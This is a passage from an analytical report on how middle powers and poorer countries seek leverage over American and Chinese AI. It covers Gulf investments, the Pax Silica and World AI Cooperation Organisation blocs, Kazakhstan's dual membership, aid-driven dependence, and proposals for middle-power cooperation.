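Critics also object that the arrangement strengthens autocracies. The rulers of the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar do not face competitive national elections, and could use advanced AI to watch and control their people. Supporters of the deals reply that these governments would otherwise buy the technology from China, which would scrutinize their use of it less. The best evidence for this reply is that G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems as it moved closer to Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Humain's use of a Chinese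 model is evidence against it, since American chips did not stop Saudi Arabia from working with China too.

The objection is weak for passive shares. A 1% stake in Anthropic at June's valuation would be worth about $9 billion, which would hardly change the power of a state whose funds already hold hundreds of billions. The objection is much stronger for computing power, because a security service can use chips directly.

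Autocratic stakeholders would also be an unreliable check on tyranny. They would have good reason to resist if the United States tried to dominate them, so they might help protect other countries' independence. But they would have much less reason to object if a small group seized power in Washington and used AI against Americans, especially if the group kept its agreements with foreign investors. Forethought's argument that partners make a project safer depends heavily on those partners being democracies.

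### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

Countries that can't afford large investments may get a stake by joining a bloc. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and its founding members signed up in Shanghai a year later.

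| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | United States | China |
| Members | Mostly US allies and suppliers, now including the EU and Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan and 28 other founders, among them Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia |
| What members hope to receive | Technology partnerships, factory jobs and a place in supply chains | Affordable open models, help with development and a role in setting standards |
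| Say over frontier AI | None over American companies' releases | A voice in discussions about rules, but no known power over Chinese companies |

Japan, South Korea, Australia and India had all joined Pax Silica by June, but their citizens still lost access to Fable 5 that month along with everyone else's. The programme asks members to make their mines, factories and ports more reliable for the United States without guaranteeing them reliable access to American AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments now plan to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they can, and build alternatives to what they can't get.

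A member country might still gain leverage in the long run by becoming a supplier that American companies can't easily replace. But Pax Silica is also meant to give the United States more than one secure source of important materials, and the more mines and factories it brings in, the easier each will be to replace.

China's offer is more secure in one respect, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. A ministry in Jakarta can keep a copy and run it without permission, and Beijing cannot withdraw it. But Beijing could still stop its companies from publishing newer models, and the best American systems remain ahead. The ministry would also need chips, which often come from American companies. A country can download an open model without joining anything, so this benefit has little to do with membership.

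Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard that Washington already has powerful allies, while Beijing has to win over other countries to build a coalition. He thinks this gives power to uncommitted "swing countries". Their power depends on Washington and Beijing continuing to compete, and on each believing that these countries might side with the other.

### Kazakhstan joins both

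Kazakhstan has so far avoided choosing between the American and Chinese blocs. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make Kazakhstan a founding member of the Chinese organisation.

Kazakhstan has two things that both sides want: minerals needed for AI hardware, and electricity cheap enough to attract data centres. It signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley", and local officials say that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a ceiling for a future project and the second is one year's investment across the economy. Still, Kazakhstan would have a lot to lose by offending either power.

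The US State Department said that a country "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives would not qualify as a trusted partner. The word "substantively" lets the US decide how much cooperation with China is too much. Kazakhstan, for example, might be allowed to attend meetings in Shanghai but not to adopt Chinese technical standards. A vague rule may be more effective than a strict one, because cautious governments will avoid any cooperation that might break it.

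Other countries are trying the same approach. Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, joined the Chinese organisation and wants to work with both sides. Singapore, an early member of Pax Silica, says it is considering joining the Chinese body too. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, thinks even Japan, one of America's closest allies, is likely to use cheaper Chinese models for less sensitive work.

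Playing both sides works best for countries that either power could lose to the other. If Kazakhstan faced a demand for exclusivity, it could ask for better terms before agreeing, but it would have less bargaining power afterwards. It might do better to sign contracts that are expensive for either power to cancel while both are still competing for it. A power station or mine would keep some of its value after a break with one bloc, but a data centre full of American chips might quickly lose much of its value.

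### Aid and dependence in poorer countries

Poorer countries usually have fewer minerals, chips or factories to bargain with, so they depend more on what others choose to give. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing AI on these terms is likely to strengthen the donors. They compare AI sharing to foreign aid, which governments have long used to win influence, and suggest that it may bring more influence than aid because recipients have fewer other donors to turn to.

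Evidence from other fields shows that promises to share often fail. Under international agreements on health, poorer countries provide genetic material for research and are supposed to share in the resulting products, but usually receive little. The United Nations has called for space exploration to benefit everyone, yet most poor countries have gained no space industry of their own. These cases are weaker evidence that sharing makes countries dependent, because little was shared.

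China's government has given grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research laboratory AidData reported by Business Standard. Some of the largest recipients are Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh and Kenya. Far more countries have received this funding than belong to China's new organisation, so governments evidently don't have to join to receive help. But China decides what to fund, and giving recipients a vote in the organisation would not necessarily change that.

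Loans can outlast the technology they pay for. Suppose a country borrows $150 million over 15 years to build a data centre, and the chips need replacing after five. If it repays the same amount of principal each year, it will still owe $100 million when the chips need replacing. It must then borrow again or accept a much less useful building. A grant leaves no debt, although the country may still rely on the donor for maintenance and new equipment.

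Depending on foreign AI can be better than going without it. A clinic that uses an American or Chinese model to read X-rays may save lives for years before losing access, and it could cope with the loss if the health ministry had kept training some radiologists.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain on behalf of poorer countries, because it is a huge market for American technology companies and OpenAI's second largest. The June episode is discouraging evidence, because India did not get an exemption despite its market and Modi's objection at the summit. American companies might have felt more pressure if the ban had lasted a year instead of 19 days, since Indian customers would have had time to move to other suppliers. This kind of leverage works slowly and mainly on companies, so India would still need them to persuade the American government.

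### Doubts about middle-power cooperation

Middle powers might resist pressure better if they worked together. ECFR's *Capability club*, published in February 2026, proposes that the EU lead a group including Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Australia and South Korea. They would pool research and open their computing facilities to one another, and could later offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese AI. According to the essay, catching up is probably too expensive for any of them alone. It recommends that the group look for cheaper routes to advanced AI, such as research on robotics.

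The columnist Gideon Rachman is much more doubtful. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 24 November 2026), he warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing just after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, a summit he found both inconsequential and chilling. If the great powers deal directly with one another, the middle powers may have trouble joining the talks at all.

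The events of June mostly support Rachman. The countries that lost access did not act together. Some talked to Lutnick about becoming trusted partners, at least one sought its own exemption, and several European governments joined an American programme while the ban was in force. But the ban was a weak test of cooperation, because it came without warning and ended in less than three weeks. Governments might have behaved differently if they had agreed on a response in advance or faced a permanent loss of access.

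Money is a more lasting obstacle. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on its largest AI computing centres, roughly a twentieth of Leicht's $500 billion estimate for a frontier project by allied democracies. Partners would have to contribute most of the difference, then agree on where to build and who could use the results. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, assumes that some dependence on the US and China is unavoidable. It lists sharing sovereignty as one of four options, along with specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, and using a mix of technologies from different countries.

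Those options can conflict. A country that aligns with Washington to keep its access to the best models may have to give up Chinese ones, and a country that specialises in a product for American data centres may hesitate to join a group that offends its main customer. Each government could reasonably choose a different option, which would prevent a group from forming.

Cooperation is easier when no member has to give up its relationship with the United States. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they respond together. Japan, Germany and India could tell one another about newly discovered software flaws and share the work of fixing them, using open models if they lost access to Mythos. This would cost far less than a frontier project. It would reduce the harm that the next withdrawal could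 do, though it wouldn't give them a say over American AI.
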